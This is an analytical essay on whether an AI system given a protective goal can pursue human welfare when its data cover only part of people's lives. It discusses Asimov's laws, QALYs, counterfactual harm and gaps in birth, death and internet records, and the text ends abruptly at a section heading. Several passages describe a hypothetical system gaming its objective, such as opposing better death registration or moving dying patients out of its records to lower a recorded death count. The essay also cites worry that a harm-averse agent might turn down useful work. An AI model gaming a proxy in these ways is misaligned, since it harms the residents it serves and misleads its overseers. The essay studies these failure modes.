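# Whether an AI system can pursue human welfare when it sees only part of human life

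## The question and the terms it needs

A protective goal is a goal of keeping people alive, unharmed or well. People proposed such goals for machines before any machine could follow one, usually in short phrases such as "preserve human life", "do no harm" or "promote human welfare". An AI system given such a goal has contact with people only through data, and much of what happens to people leaves no data. Whether the system can still pursue the goal, and in what sense, is a problem in AI safety that draws on the philosophy of welfare, the theory of decisions under incomplete information and, for its early history, science fiction.

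Suppose a town of thirty thousand people gives an AI system the job of keeping its residents alive and well. The system receives only hospital records, residents' messages on the town's network, and camera feeds from streets and public buildings. It can dispatch ambulances, book appointments, send messages and advise the council. The *state* is everything that is true of the town at a given time, whether or not anyone records it: who has a fever, who has hardly eaten since a funeral, which stair has a loose board. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the system as data. People have observations too, and those of a nurse on her rounds are very different from the system's.

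*Partial observability* is the condition in which different states can produce the same observation. A man of eighty who lives alone has sent no message since last evening. He may be asleep with his phone switched off, or he may be lying on the kitchen floor. No camera covers the kitchen and the hospital has no entry for him, so the system has the same data in both cases. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation it can distinguish, so any policy must treat these two cases the same way. The town could send someone round after every silent night, which would disturb many sleepers, or wait until noon, which would leave a man who had fallen on the floor until then. No policy can both help the man if he has fallen and let him sleep if he hasn't, unless a further observation, such as a message from a neighbour, separates the two states.

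The *objective*, also called a reward or utility function, is the function that designers build or train the system to maximize. What the town wants depends on the state, but the system can calculate only from what it has observed, so the council picks something countable, perhaps the number of residents alive at the end of the year minus a penalty for each hospital admission. This is a *proxy objective*, which stands in for what people want but captures only part of it. This one is already flawed, because a resident who needs the hospital but stays home improves the score as long as he survives.

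Designers can also avoid writing a formula by using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare the system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. For example, council staff might read many pairs of plans for a week of hard frost and mark the better plan in each pair. The result is still a proxy, because it depends on how the plans look to the staff, who didn't see what happened in residents' homes either.

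### Three gaps

Knowledge can go missing between life and the data, and the man on the kitchen floor is a case of that. Now suppose that the council wires every room in town, so that every fall, cough and quarrel reaches the system. A second gap remains, between what people value and the written objective. The system could prevent a good many deaths by keeping residents indoors, and nothing in a count of living residents weighs against doing so. Freedom is an *attribute*, one feature of the world that people care about, and more cameras will not put it into an objective that leaves it out. (The cameras in the bedrooms have also cost the residents something that the count omits.)

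*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. Suppose the system learned from ten years of the town's records, and then the main employer closes, or a new drug reaches the streets whose effects look like drunkenness on camera. The sensors work as well as before and the objective has not changed, but the patterns the system learned no longer hold.

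These gaps contribute to one another. A council tends to write its objective in terms of what the hospital already counts, and the system has learned little from groups that rarely appear in the records. But each gap needs a different fix, and people can easily mistake fixing one for fixing them all.

### Asimov's First Law

The best-known protective goal for a machine comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His First Law of Robotics says that a robot may not injure a person or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second and Third Laws, which require obedience to orders and self-preservation, rank below it. According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the First Law appeared on its own in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and Asimov formally stated all three in "Runaround" in March 1942. Read literally, the First Law covers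 every harm to a person, whether or not the robot observes it.

Asimov's story "Liar!" is about a robot that can read minds. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's robot stories as a thought experiment in machine design and used this robot to show how hard it is to define harm. The robot counts hurt feelings as injuries, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. It has better access to human feelings than any real system has, but it still goes wrong because its definition of harm is bad. Having more complete data about people did not bring its objective closer to their values.

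Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) shows the opposite problem. The detective Elijah Baley, investigating a murder on a planet where robots do all the work, finds that robots can kill without knowingly breaking any law. *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), a podcast episode with the robot philosopher Sean Welsh, quotes a passage in which one robot poisons an arrow, not knowing that the substance is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy. Clarke describes a version in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the general point that a criminal can divide a crime into tasks for several robots so that no single robot can recognise its own part. Each robot's observations are consistent with no crime taking place. The same thing could happen in the town without a criminal, if one program changed a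 prescription and another arranged the delivery, each working from records that looked in order.

Baley angrily accuses the roboticists of leaving key words out of the law. The full version, which Clarke quotes, forbids a robot only to do what "to its knowledge" would hurt someone, or to stand by when it knows that harm will follow.

The amendment turns an impossible rule into one that a robot can keep, because the robot is now responsible only for harms it knows about. This makes ignorance an excuse. Welsh, explaining the original law, imagined a robot on its way to buy milk that passes a child drowning in a pond. The original law requires the robot to rescue the child. Under the amended law, a robot whose camera points at the pavement has done nothing wrong, and nothing obliges it to point the camera anywhere else. A town system that received only hospital records could keep the amended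 law more easily than one that also had street cameras, because it would know about fewer harms. A designer who cared only about compliance could therefore improve it by removing sensors.

The obvious fix is a duty to find out, but someone then has to decide how much finding out is enough, and Clarke saw that difficulty too. A robot can protect a person in danger at once, or it can first collect more data. During the delay it may find a better plan or a second person in worse danger, but the first person may die.

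Clarke described a robot as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" in discussing how it tries to preserve itself under the Third Law. In the second part of the article he made the wider claim that many of the difficulties in the stories arose because the robots were "less than omniscient". In one of his examples, which illustrates the gap between training and use, a robot without first-aid training moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. In another, from the story "The Machine That Won the War", a computer that is supposed to be running a war receives limited and poor data because the enemy has been attacking its receptors. Its managers each hide the problem from the others to protect morale, and each adjusts the figures by intuition. The executive director, unaware of the adjustments, largely ignores the output and uses his own judgment. Clarke concluded that laws for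 robots work only as part of a larger system, and that inadequate senses or reasoning would undermine them however well they were worded. Because this conclusion rests on fiction and on argument from fiction, it doesn't establish how often real systems fail, but it has held up well as a list of ways they could fail.

Bartneck added that the robot "might not know that it does not know", a complication that Baley's wording does not cover. If a hospital file lacks a blood pressure reading, the gap is visible. But a resident who has never registered with a doctor, owns no phone and seldom goes out has no file in which a gap could appear, so the system has no reason to look for him.

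Asimov's last major revision of the laws required robots to know more. In 1985 he added a Zeroth Law, ranked above the others, under which a robot may not injure humanity or let it come to harm. A character in the same novel asks the robot whether it can see or point to an injury to humanity. Clarke commented that probabilities are far harder to estimate for groups of people than for individuals. The town's instruction has a somewhat similar problem, since "the people of the town" can mean each resident or the town as a whole.

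Researchers have continued to use the First Law. Weld and Etzioni took up the formal definition of harm in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists Asimov's laws among its manual "constitutions", or written sets of rules for a robot's behaviour. It includes the 1942 version and the 1985 version with the Zeroth Law, neither of which contains Baley's words about knowledge.

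### What welfare is, and how much of it shows

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and they differ in how much of welfare an AI system could observe. Some philosophers hold that welfare is felt experience, such as enjoyment and the absence of pain. The system can observe only outward signs of that experience, such as a complaint in a message, a limp or a prescription for painkillers, and stoical people show fewer of them. Others hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Desires are easier to observe, since people state them and act on them. But people choose among the things they can afford, they often keep quiet about what they want most, and a desire can be fulfilled or frustrated without the person ever knowing. For example, observing a woman who wants her brother abroad to be safe may not show whether he is. On the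 third account, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and the usual lists include health, knowledge, friendship and freedom. Some of these leave records, especially health and schooling. Friendship leaves a record of messages, but a couple getting divorced may exchange as many messages as close friends do.

The accounts can disagree even when nothing is hidden from the system. Bartneck asked Welsh whether a robot should step in when he eats fast food. Welsh answered that one greasy burger does little harm, that one every night for ten or twenty years might bring on a heart condition, and that a robot that kept nagging would annoy its owner, who might well think he was the boss of his own life. On the first account, the man's enjoyment of the burger is weighed against how any later illness would feel. On the second, it matters whether he wants the burger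 more than he wants to be healthy at sixty. On the third, his health has to be weighed against his freedom. A street camera could record every visit to the counter, but the footage would not settle which account is right. The system's designers have to take some position on that, if only by default.

### Three meanings of "meaningfully pursue"

Pursuing human welfare can mean aiming at welfare itself rather than at its traces in the data. Suppose a town's AI system has two plans for reducing the number of recorded deaths. One sends nurses to residents with untreated heart disease. The other transfers dying patients to a hospital across the county line, which doesn't share its records with the system. Both plans lower the count by the same amount, so a system that aims at the count has no reason to prefer either, while one that aims at welfare chooses the nurses, as long as it can tell what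 each plan would do to the patients. This tests only what the system aims at, and a system that passes can still do badly. Doctors and parents aim at the welfare of people they know only in part, and they sometimes harm them.

A more practical reading is that the system improves welfare on average, compared with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person had the system acted differently. On this reading the system doesn't have to aim at welfare, just as a smoke alarm saves lives without any concept of it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because each winter in the town happens only once, with the system or without it, so any figure for the improvement is an estimate. An average improvement can also include serious losses. If the system prevents forty deaths in a year but causes five by drawing ambulances away from streets that need them, thirty-five more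 people are alive than otherwise would be, but the five who died may all have lived in the part of town with the fewest cameras.

The most demanding reading of "pursue human welfare" is to guarantee that welfare will not be damaged. Such a guarantee has to hold in every state that fits the data, however unlikely. Suppose a street camera shows a woman whose face droops on one side and whose speech has slurred. She is probably having a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot and some from a bleed, and the two can look the same from outside. If the cause is a clot, a drug that dissolves clots may save her and withholding it may leave her disabled, but the drug may kill her if the cause is a bleed. Until someone scans her brain, no policy about the drug is safe in both cases. The scan helps because it adds an observation that distinguishes a clot from a bleed, which better intentions or a faster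 computer working on the same footage could not do.

One could ask for a weaker guarantee, that the system will do no damage by its own acts, and drop the First Law's clause about inaction. A system that is switched off meets this standard. Asimov explored the idea in a story that Clarke discusses. Robots kept rescuing people from brief and fairly harmless exposure to gamma radiation, so officials obtained robots that could not injure a human but had no duty to prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, but would then have no duty to catch it.

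Designers can instead limit what the system can do, so that a guarantee depends less on what it knows. For example, a town system with no control over the pharmacy cannot prescribe the wrong drug. Such limits remove many ways of doing harm, but fewer than it seems, since the second robot in the poisoning case only needed to be able to carry a glass of milk to a table.

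## Turning "protect human life" into an objective

To build a system that protects human life, someone has to pick a quantity for it to increase. *Deaths avoided* is the obvious candidate. Everyone dies eventually, so the quantity needs a time limit. A town might estimate how many residents would have died this year without the system, perhaps from earlier years or from a similar town without it, and subtract the number who did die. The number who did die comes from the death register, and few records about people are more reliable. The estimate can be wrong. If the winter is mild, for example, it may credit the system with avoiding forty deaths that the mild weather prevented.

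A system that maximizes deaths avoided in a year counts a resident only by whether he is alive on the last day. Saving a child from drowning adds one to the total, and so does keeping a 93-year-old man on a ventilator through December, even if he dies on 2 January. Pain, blindness and loneliness affect the total only if they kill someone before the year ends.

*Life-years* weight each death avoided by how long the person goes on to live. Saving a woman of thirty who can expect to reach eighty-two adds fifty-two life-years, while saving a man of eighty-five adds perhaps six. Because observing actual lifespans could take half a century, analysts use life tables, which give the average remaining years for people of each age. A table that describes the town more closely also reflects more of whatever shortens lives there. If a table by street shows that residents of the poorest street die ten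 years early, a system with one free ambulance and a call from each of two streets, the poorest and a richer one, has a reason to send it to the richer street. Life-years also count a year in constant pain as much as a year of good health.

Health economists deal with the pain by weighting each year for health, which gives the *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY. For a person who spends t₁ years in one state of health, t₂ years in the next and so on,

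QALYs = q₁ × t₁ + q₂ × t₂ + …

where the weight q is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. The benefit of a treatment is the person's QALYs with it minus her QALYs without it. Suppose a woman of seventy has a worn-out hip and twelve years to live. Without an operation she spends them at a weight of 0.6, which comes to 7.2 QALYs. With one she spends a year recovering at 0.5 and eleven years at 0.8, which comes to 9.3, so the operation is worth 2.1. A cancer drug that gives another patient three extra years at 0.5 is worth 1.5. In life-years the drug would have won by three to nothing.

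Computing QALYs takes much more observation than counting deaths. Someone has to track each person's health over time, usually by asking about walking, washing, pain and low mood. Someone also has to set a weight for each state of health. In one common method, interviewers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state, and an answer of six gives a weight of 0.6. People who have never used a wheelchair may answer differently from people who use one every day, so the weights can depend on whom the interviewers ask. Disabled people also object that QALYs favor saving healthier people. Ten more years for someone whose weight cannot rise above 0.6 are worth 6 QALYs, against 10 for someone in full health, so a system maximizing QALYs would save the second person if it could save only one. Freedom and companionship count only as far as they affect people's answers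 about their health.

Deaths, life-years and QALYs are all totals, so a system that prevents forty deaths and causes five scores the same as one that prevents thirty-five and causes none. Most people would prefer the second, and an objective of *harm avoided* is meant to capture that preference. Computing it requires a definition of harm, as well as knowing what happened to each person and whether the system caused it.

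### Constraints instead of a score

In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994), the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni looked for a definition of harm that a planning program could use. They posed four questions: how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without too much computation, what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and the program does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

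They considered giving the program a utility function but set the idea aside because finding the best plan can mean examining every plan. Their planner instead accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking certain constraints. A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that no action may make false, such as that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding an action, the planner checks each of its effects against each constraint. It can disregard a conflict if the effect was already true at the start. Otherwise it can prevent the circumstances in which the action has that effect, or satisfy the constraint another way, here by copying the file to tape first. If neither works, it leaves the action out and looks for another. If it can reach the goal only by breaking a constraint, it should refuse the order.

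A *restore* constraint is weaker than a dont-disturb constraint. The condition may lapse while the plan runs, but the planner tries to restore it by the end. For example, a program might unpack an old mail file to search it and then pack it again. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore constraints.

Both kinds of constraint make the planner responsible only for changes from the world as it found it. Under a dont-disturb constraint that every home has heating, the town's planner could not cut off anyone's heating, but it could leave a house cold that was already cold when it started. This is close to the standard of doing no damage by one's own acts.

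People must give the planner a list of protected conditions in advance, along with a complete and correct description of the initial state and of every effect of every action. The method also assumes that each action has a predictable result and that only the planner's actions change anything. These assumptions don't hold in a town. For example, the planner might schedule a repair that cuts the power to a block of flats for an afternoon, when a man who lives there depends on an electric oxygen machine that appears in no record. The plan would pass every check, even if one of the constraints was against interrupting anyone's oxygen.

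Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have solved this, and they ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also sketched an answer to their question about people who harm themselves. A constraint could name the people whose actions it covers, so that a constraint on "everyone" would have the agent prevent violations by anybody. But they noted that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away something they are still using, and that users would probably find this extremely annoying. They added that without complete information, the agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers. A town system under such a constraint could always justify monitoring more homes.

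### Why the list is never finished

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that nobody can list everything an AI system's objective should cover, and they compared the system's designer to a person drafting a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can't normally write one. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for those they can foresee may cost more than it saves. They may also leave out a matter because neither of them can observe it or because they couldn't prove it to a court. Sometimes they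 leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more.

A reward function has gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called its misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". People nevertheless get by with incomplete contracts. Suppose a man pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because law and custom fill the gap. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

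From this they conjectured that any robust solution will need to let AI systems draw on norms outside their own reward functions. They wanted the system to work out, as the worker does, what the community would say about a vase, because they thought writing a community's norms into the system was as impossible as writing a complete contract. The paper offers no system that can work this out. A protective goal also raises a difficulty that doesn't arise in the vase example, where the worker can see the vase. A robot that had learned all of law and custom but had no camera facing the floor would still break it. Courts and neighbours also fill gaps by responding to harms they notice, so they may miss a man who dies alone at home and cannot complain.

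In their work on contracts, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving to drill pupils for the test, so a fixed salary can work better. There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, something similar happens to the attributes an AI system's objective omits. A council that can count deaths but not loneliness might therefore do better to reward its system less for lowering the death count, even though that is the best measure it has.

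### Harm compared with what would have happened

Weld and Etzioni avoided defining harm to a person by protecting a list of conditions. The leading definition in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a number. Their method starts with a *default action* for comparison, such as giving no treatment. It also needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that fix how a person's outcome depends on the action, her circumstances and factors nobody has observed, such as her genes. With the model one can hold those factors fixed, change only the action and calculate what would have happened to the same person. If U measures how well off she is,

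harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − U in fact)

where the average runs over what might have happened to her under the default action, given what did happen. Benefit is the same expression with the two U's exchanged. The maximum stops a gain from counting as negative harm.

Richens and colleagues proved that the expected gain in welfare from an action, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximizes expected welfare will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. The designer can make the system more averse to causing harm by having it maximize welfare minus λ times the harm, with a larger λ for greater aversion.

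The main example involves two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A saves 60% of the patients who would have died and harms nobody. Drug B cures the disease in everyone, but an unforeseeable allergic reaction kills 20% of patients at random. Half of those killed would have died of the disease anyway, but the other half, 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment.

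| Out of 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, survive with the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, die with the drug | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived untreated, survive with the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, die with the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Alive at the end | 80 | 80 |

Drug A has a benefit of 30 and a harm of 0, and drug B has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10, so each leaves 30 more people alive than no treatment would. A trial of either drug that measures only survival finds 50% alive in the untreated group and 80% in the treated group. Each patient is in only one group, so the trial can't show which row of the table she belongs to. Random assignment makes the groups comparable but doesn't provide this information. The *probability of benefit* is the chance that a patient does better with a treatment than without it. *Sharp symbolic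 nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes it as commonly misunderstood, because even a randomised trial cannot determine it without strong, untestable assumptions.

The trial does limit how many patients the drug could have harmed. Write μ₀ for the share who survive untreated and μ₁ for the share who survive with the drug. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, showed that

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

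and that if survival rates are all one knows, no narrower range is possible. The upper limit holds because a harmed patient must be among those who would have lived untreated and also among those who die with the drug. The lower limit rises above zero only if the drug reduces survival, since someone must then account for the drop. With μ₀ = 0.5 and μ₁ = 0.8, the range runs from max(−0.3, 0) = 0 to min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. Drug A is at the bottom of the range and drug B is in the middle. A drug at the top would save all fifty patients who would have died and kill twenty of the fifty who would have lived, again leaving eighty alive.

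One way to fill the gap is to assume that a patient's outcome with the drug is independent of her outcome without it. The share harmed is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which is right for drug B and wrong for drug A. Assuming the worst gives 20% for both drugs, so a cautious system still can't choose between them. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the ends of such a range occur only in extreme cases, but drug A, which harms nobody, is one of them.

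More observation helps because applying the same limits within groups of similar patients, as Kallus did, can narrow the overall range. Suppose a blood test could reveal the allergy to drug B. Among allergic patients, half survive untreated and none survive with the drug, so both limits on the share harmed are 50%. All other patients survive with the drug, so both of their limits are zero. Allergic patients are a fifth of the total, so the drug harms exactly 10% of all patients. Kallus also proved that trial data can settle the figure exactly only in cases like this one, where within each group the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it, and few real tests sort patients that cleanly.

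### The theorem on factual objectives

Survival is a *factual* objective, which means you can calculate it from the action, the circumstances and the outcome, without asking what else could have happened. A reward learned from people's ratings of actions and outcomes is also factual. Richens and colleagues proved that all factual objectives have the weakness that the two drugs illustrate.

The theorem concerns a single choice between at least three actions, one of which is the default. It assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome. It also assumes that, for any two of the actions, the best result of either is better for the person than the worst result of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated breaks this condition. The theorem uses the definition of harm above, and calls a policy *strictly harmful* if it sometimes takes an action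 when another would give at least as much expected welfare and cause less expected harm. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a policy can maximize the objective and still be strictly harmful. Retraining the system after the change does not prevent this.

The proof constructs two worlds in which the first of two actions does more harm than the second in one world and less in the other. Each action has the same outcome statistics in both worlds. A factual objective depends only on those statistics, so it ranks the actions the same way in both worlds and permits the more harmful action in at least one of them. Suppose the designers of a medical system learn that drug B kills people and add a penalty for deaths that follow it. The penalty works until the manufacturer reformulates both drugs and drug A becomes the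 one that kills. The survival figures don't change, so even after retraining, the system now steers patients towards drug A.

This result shows that such changes can occur, but it does not estimate how often. Richens and colleagues also proved that maximizing welfare minus the harm penalty is never strictly harmful, but their proof assumes the system already has the true causal model. Survival figures cannot supply that model because they are identical in the two worlds, so the system needs other evidence, such as post-mortem examinations that reveal an allergic reaction.

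They tried the method on a published model of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. In the model, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how a patient's response to a dose relates to how that patient would have responded without it. Trials that compare groups of patients cannot test these assumptions.

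### Objections to the comparison

Some philosophers would give up on defining harm. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, thought harm could be defined, but not simply by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp where a rebel group was about to kill everyone anyway. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so under the simple comparison it did not harm them.

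Richens and colleagues handle such cases by leaving part of the causal model out of the comparison. They hold the rebels' behavior fixed as it actually was, with nobody killed, and ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would have lived, so the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues objected that this gives no rule for deciding which parts to leave out. The reply is that no such rule exists, because people ask different questions about harm. For example, a thief who takes one dollar from a man harms him, even if another thief was about to take two. A woman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably doesn't harm him, although the two cases have the same causal structure. The reply seems right, but it means that the system's builders have to decide in advance which question about harm it should answer.

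The choice of default raises a similar problem. If a man keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend, the friend is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but few people would say the man harmed him. The harm is zero if the default is keeping the clubs. But suppose a doctor gives a patient the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argued that the guideline treatment is the natural default, which would mean the drug did no harm even though it killed the patient. Richens and colleagues answered that a default is only a baseline for comparison. Every action is harmless compared with itself, so the way to find out whether the drug hurt the patient is to compare it with no drug. For the town's system, failing to send an ambulance can be a harm if the default is the service the town had before, but never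 if the default is that the system does nothing.

Beckers and colleagues instead proposed a *default utility*, a level of welfare a person can reasonably expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative could have left her better off. Not tipping a waiter may then harm him in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a European country where he expects none. The researchers count this flexibility as an advantage and acknowledge that people will disagree about the right level.

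Richens and colleagues responded with cases that the rival definition gets wrong. In one, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried to save him. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier even though the soldier would have died either way. A version that measures the amount of harm also counts drug A as harmful, because it compares each patient's outcome with the best outcome that any available action would have given her. If the allergy is independent of everything else, sixteen of the twenty patients who die on drug A would have survived on drug B. Doctors would not normally say that drug A had harmed those sixteen, though their deaths are a reason to want a test that matches patients to drugs.

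Neither definition specifies how much weight harm should have. Suppose an improved drug B still cures the disease in everyone but kills 15% of patients instead of 20%. Survival rises to 85%, and 7.5% of patients die who would have lived. With λ = 1, the improved drug scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, while drug A scores 0.80. The harm-averse system therefore gives everyone drug A, and five more patients in every hundred die than would have died on the improved drug. Any λ above two-thirds leads to the same choice. A patient who cared only about surviving and didn't know whether she was allergic would choose the improved drug.

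## How much of human life reaches the data

To calculate deaths avoided, QALYs or harm, a system needs records of what happened to particular people. A record exists only because somebody filled in a form, went to a clinic, typed a message, walked past a camera or answered an interviewer's questions. Most people in rich countries do all of these things fairly often, but many people elsewhere don't. Everywhere, much of life happens between these events and goes unrecorded.

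### Births, deaths and censuses

A person usually enters official data through birth registration, which records their name, their parents, and the date and place of birth. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) reports that 77% of the world's children under five are registered, up from 75% in 2019, and that 150 million are not. UNICEF's *Policy Solutions Report* (2025) repeats the 150 million figure and adds that 55 million children lack birth certificates. Presumably these children are registered, since unregistered children have no certificate either. They are in the data, but their parents may be unable to prove it at a clinic or school.

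The 150 million is an estimate, because a register can't count the children who aren't in it. In most low- and middle-income countries, household surveys are the only source (Our World in Data, 2026). Interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about the children there, so they miss children who live on the street. Registers and surveys can also give different figures for the same country. Registers usually give the share of all births that parents report, often within a deadline, while surveys usually give the share of under-fives who are registered at all. A girl whose parents register her at three would count as registered in a survey, but not in a register figure that only includes births reported by the deadline.

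Survey teams generally draw their sample of homes from a census. The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 17* (2026) lists 31 countries or areas that held no census between 2015 and 2024, 14 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Where the last census is old, new settlements may be missing from the list of places an interviewer could visit.

Many deaths are never registered. Karlinsky, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compiled figures for 193 countries from 2015 to 2019. Registration was complete in Europe and North America, but in many developing countries it covered only 40% to 75% of deaths, and for many African countries he found no registration data. Eco-Business' *Major gains in civil registration in Asia and the Pacific* cites a United Nations estimate of 6.9 million unregistered deaths a year in that region.

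Knowing that someone died is also less useful than knowing why. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), the yearly compilation of the World Health Organization, follows the deaths of 2023 through the stages at which information drops out:

| Deaths in 2023 | Number | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 61 million | 100% |
| Reported to WHO with a cause | 21 million | 34% |
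| Reported with a detailed cause code | 15 million | 25% |
| Reported with a meaningful cause | 12 million | 20% |

The gap between the last two rows consists of deaths recorded with only a vague cause. The table covers what governments send to WHO, so national archives may hold some of the missing causes. According to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), only 18% of countries report their mortality data within a year, and nearly a third have never reported causes of death.

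Death registers are reliable in rich countries, but elsewhere they can miss many deaths. Suppose an AI system has the job of reducing deaths in a country that registers half of them, and a campaign raises registration to 60%. Recorded deaths go up by a fifth, although no more people have died. If the system's objective is to reduce recorded deaths, it has a reason to oppose the campaign.

Recorded deaths can fall because fewer deaths are being recorded. The United Nations' *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026) counts at least 7,900 people who died or disappeared while migrating in 2025, down 14% from a record 9,197 in 2024. It attributes the drop to more deaths going unrecorded, because humanitarian groups had lost funding and access to the places where people were dying.

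Statisticians can sometimes recover part of what a record omits. For the COVID-19 pandemic, they took deaths from all causes and subtracted the number expected from earlier years. Using this method, WHO estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. For each reported death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine in 2023, largely because countries were testing less. The method doesn't depend on testing, but it needs a reasonable count of all deaths, and countries with the weakest registers have to use models to fill in that count too.

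National totals are of limited use for deciding where to send help. The UN Statistics Division reports that an index of countries' capacity to produce health statistics rose from 42 to 51 out of 100 between 2016 and 2024, but the part covering small districts rose by only three points from a very low base. Donors cut aid abruptly in early 2025, and the production of statistics slowed first in countries that had relied on that aid for it.

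### Clinics, phones and questionnaires

Between birth and death, most official data about people come from the services they use. A clinic's file records the patient's complaint, diagnosis, prescription and bill, but not the months in which the patient put off coming. Money is a common reason for putting off care. WHO counts 1.6 billion people who were living in poverty or fell into it because of what they paid for health care in 2022. In the clinic's data, people who stay home to avoid the bill can't be distinguished from people who are well.

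Phones reach more people than clinics do, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 2 billion people are still offline and 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. It is also higher among men than women (79% against 74%), in cities than in rural areas (82% against 63%), and among people aged 15 to 24 than among everyone else (86% against 74%). These figures are less certain than they look, since ITU raised its 2025 estimate of internet users by 100 million in the same release.

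A system that learns about people from their phones learns most about young men in rich cities. Although 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal, about a fifth of humanity has that coverage and doesn't use it. Price is part of the reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual target for affordability. People who are online also use very different amounts of data. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones.

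Many people read online but write little, and what they write is mostly in a few languages. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which many developers build their training data, is a little over 40% English, and model developers have often filtered it to raise that share. Meta reported in 2023 that English made up 89.7% of the training text for its Llama 2 models. German, the next most common language identified, made up 0.17%. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages by the data available for them and found that 88%, spoken by about a billion people, had practically none. Developers have since collected text in many more of these languages, but those behind the strongest current models seldom publish how much of their training text is in each language.

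Sensors don't depend on anyone's willingness to write, but they record movement and sound without the reasons for them. A wristband that detects falls gives the same flat signal whether its owner is sitting quietly or has left it on the bedside table. A camera outside a woman's house would show that she has stopped going out in the evenings, but not whether the reason is a new baby, a new fear of the street or a new television.

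Often the only way to learn what happens in a home is to ask. The United Nations estimates from household surveys that 1.6 billion children, two in three, regularly suffer violent punishment at home. Hospitals and police forces see very little of this. Interviewers usually ask the adults in charge of the child, so the true number may be higher. Surveys miss what people won't admit to a stranger and what nobody thought to ask about. They also happen only every few years, which is often enough for a national estimate but too seldom for someone who needs help now.

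### Cost in place of illness

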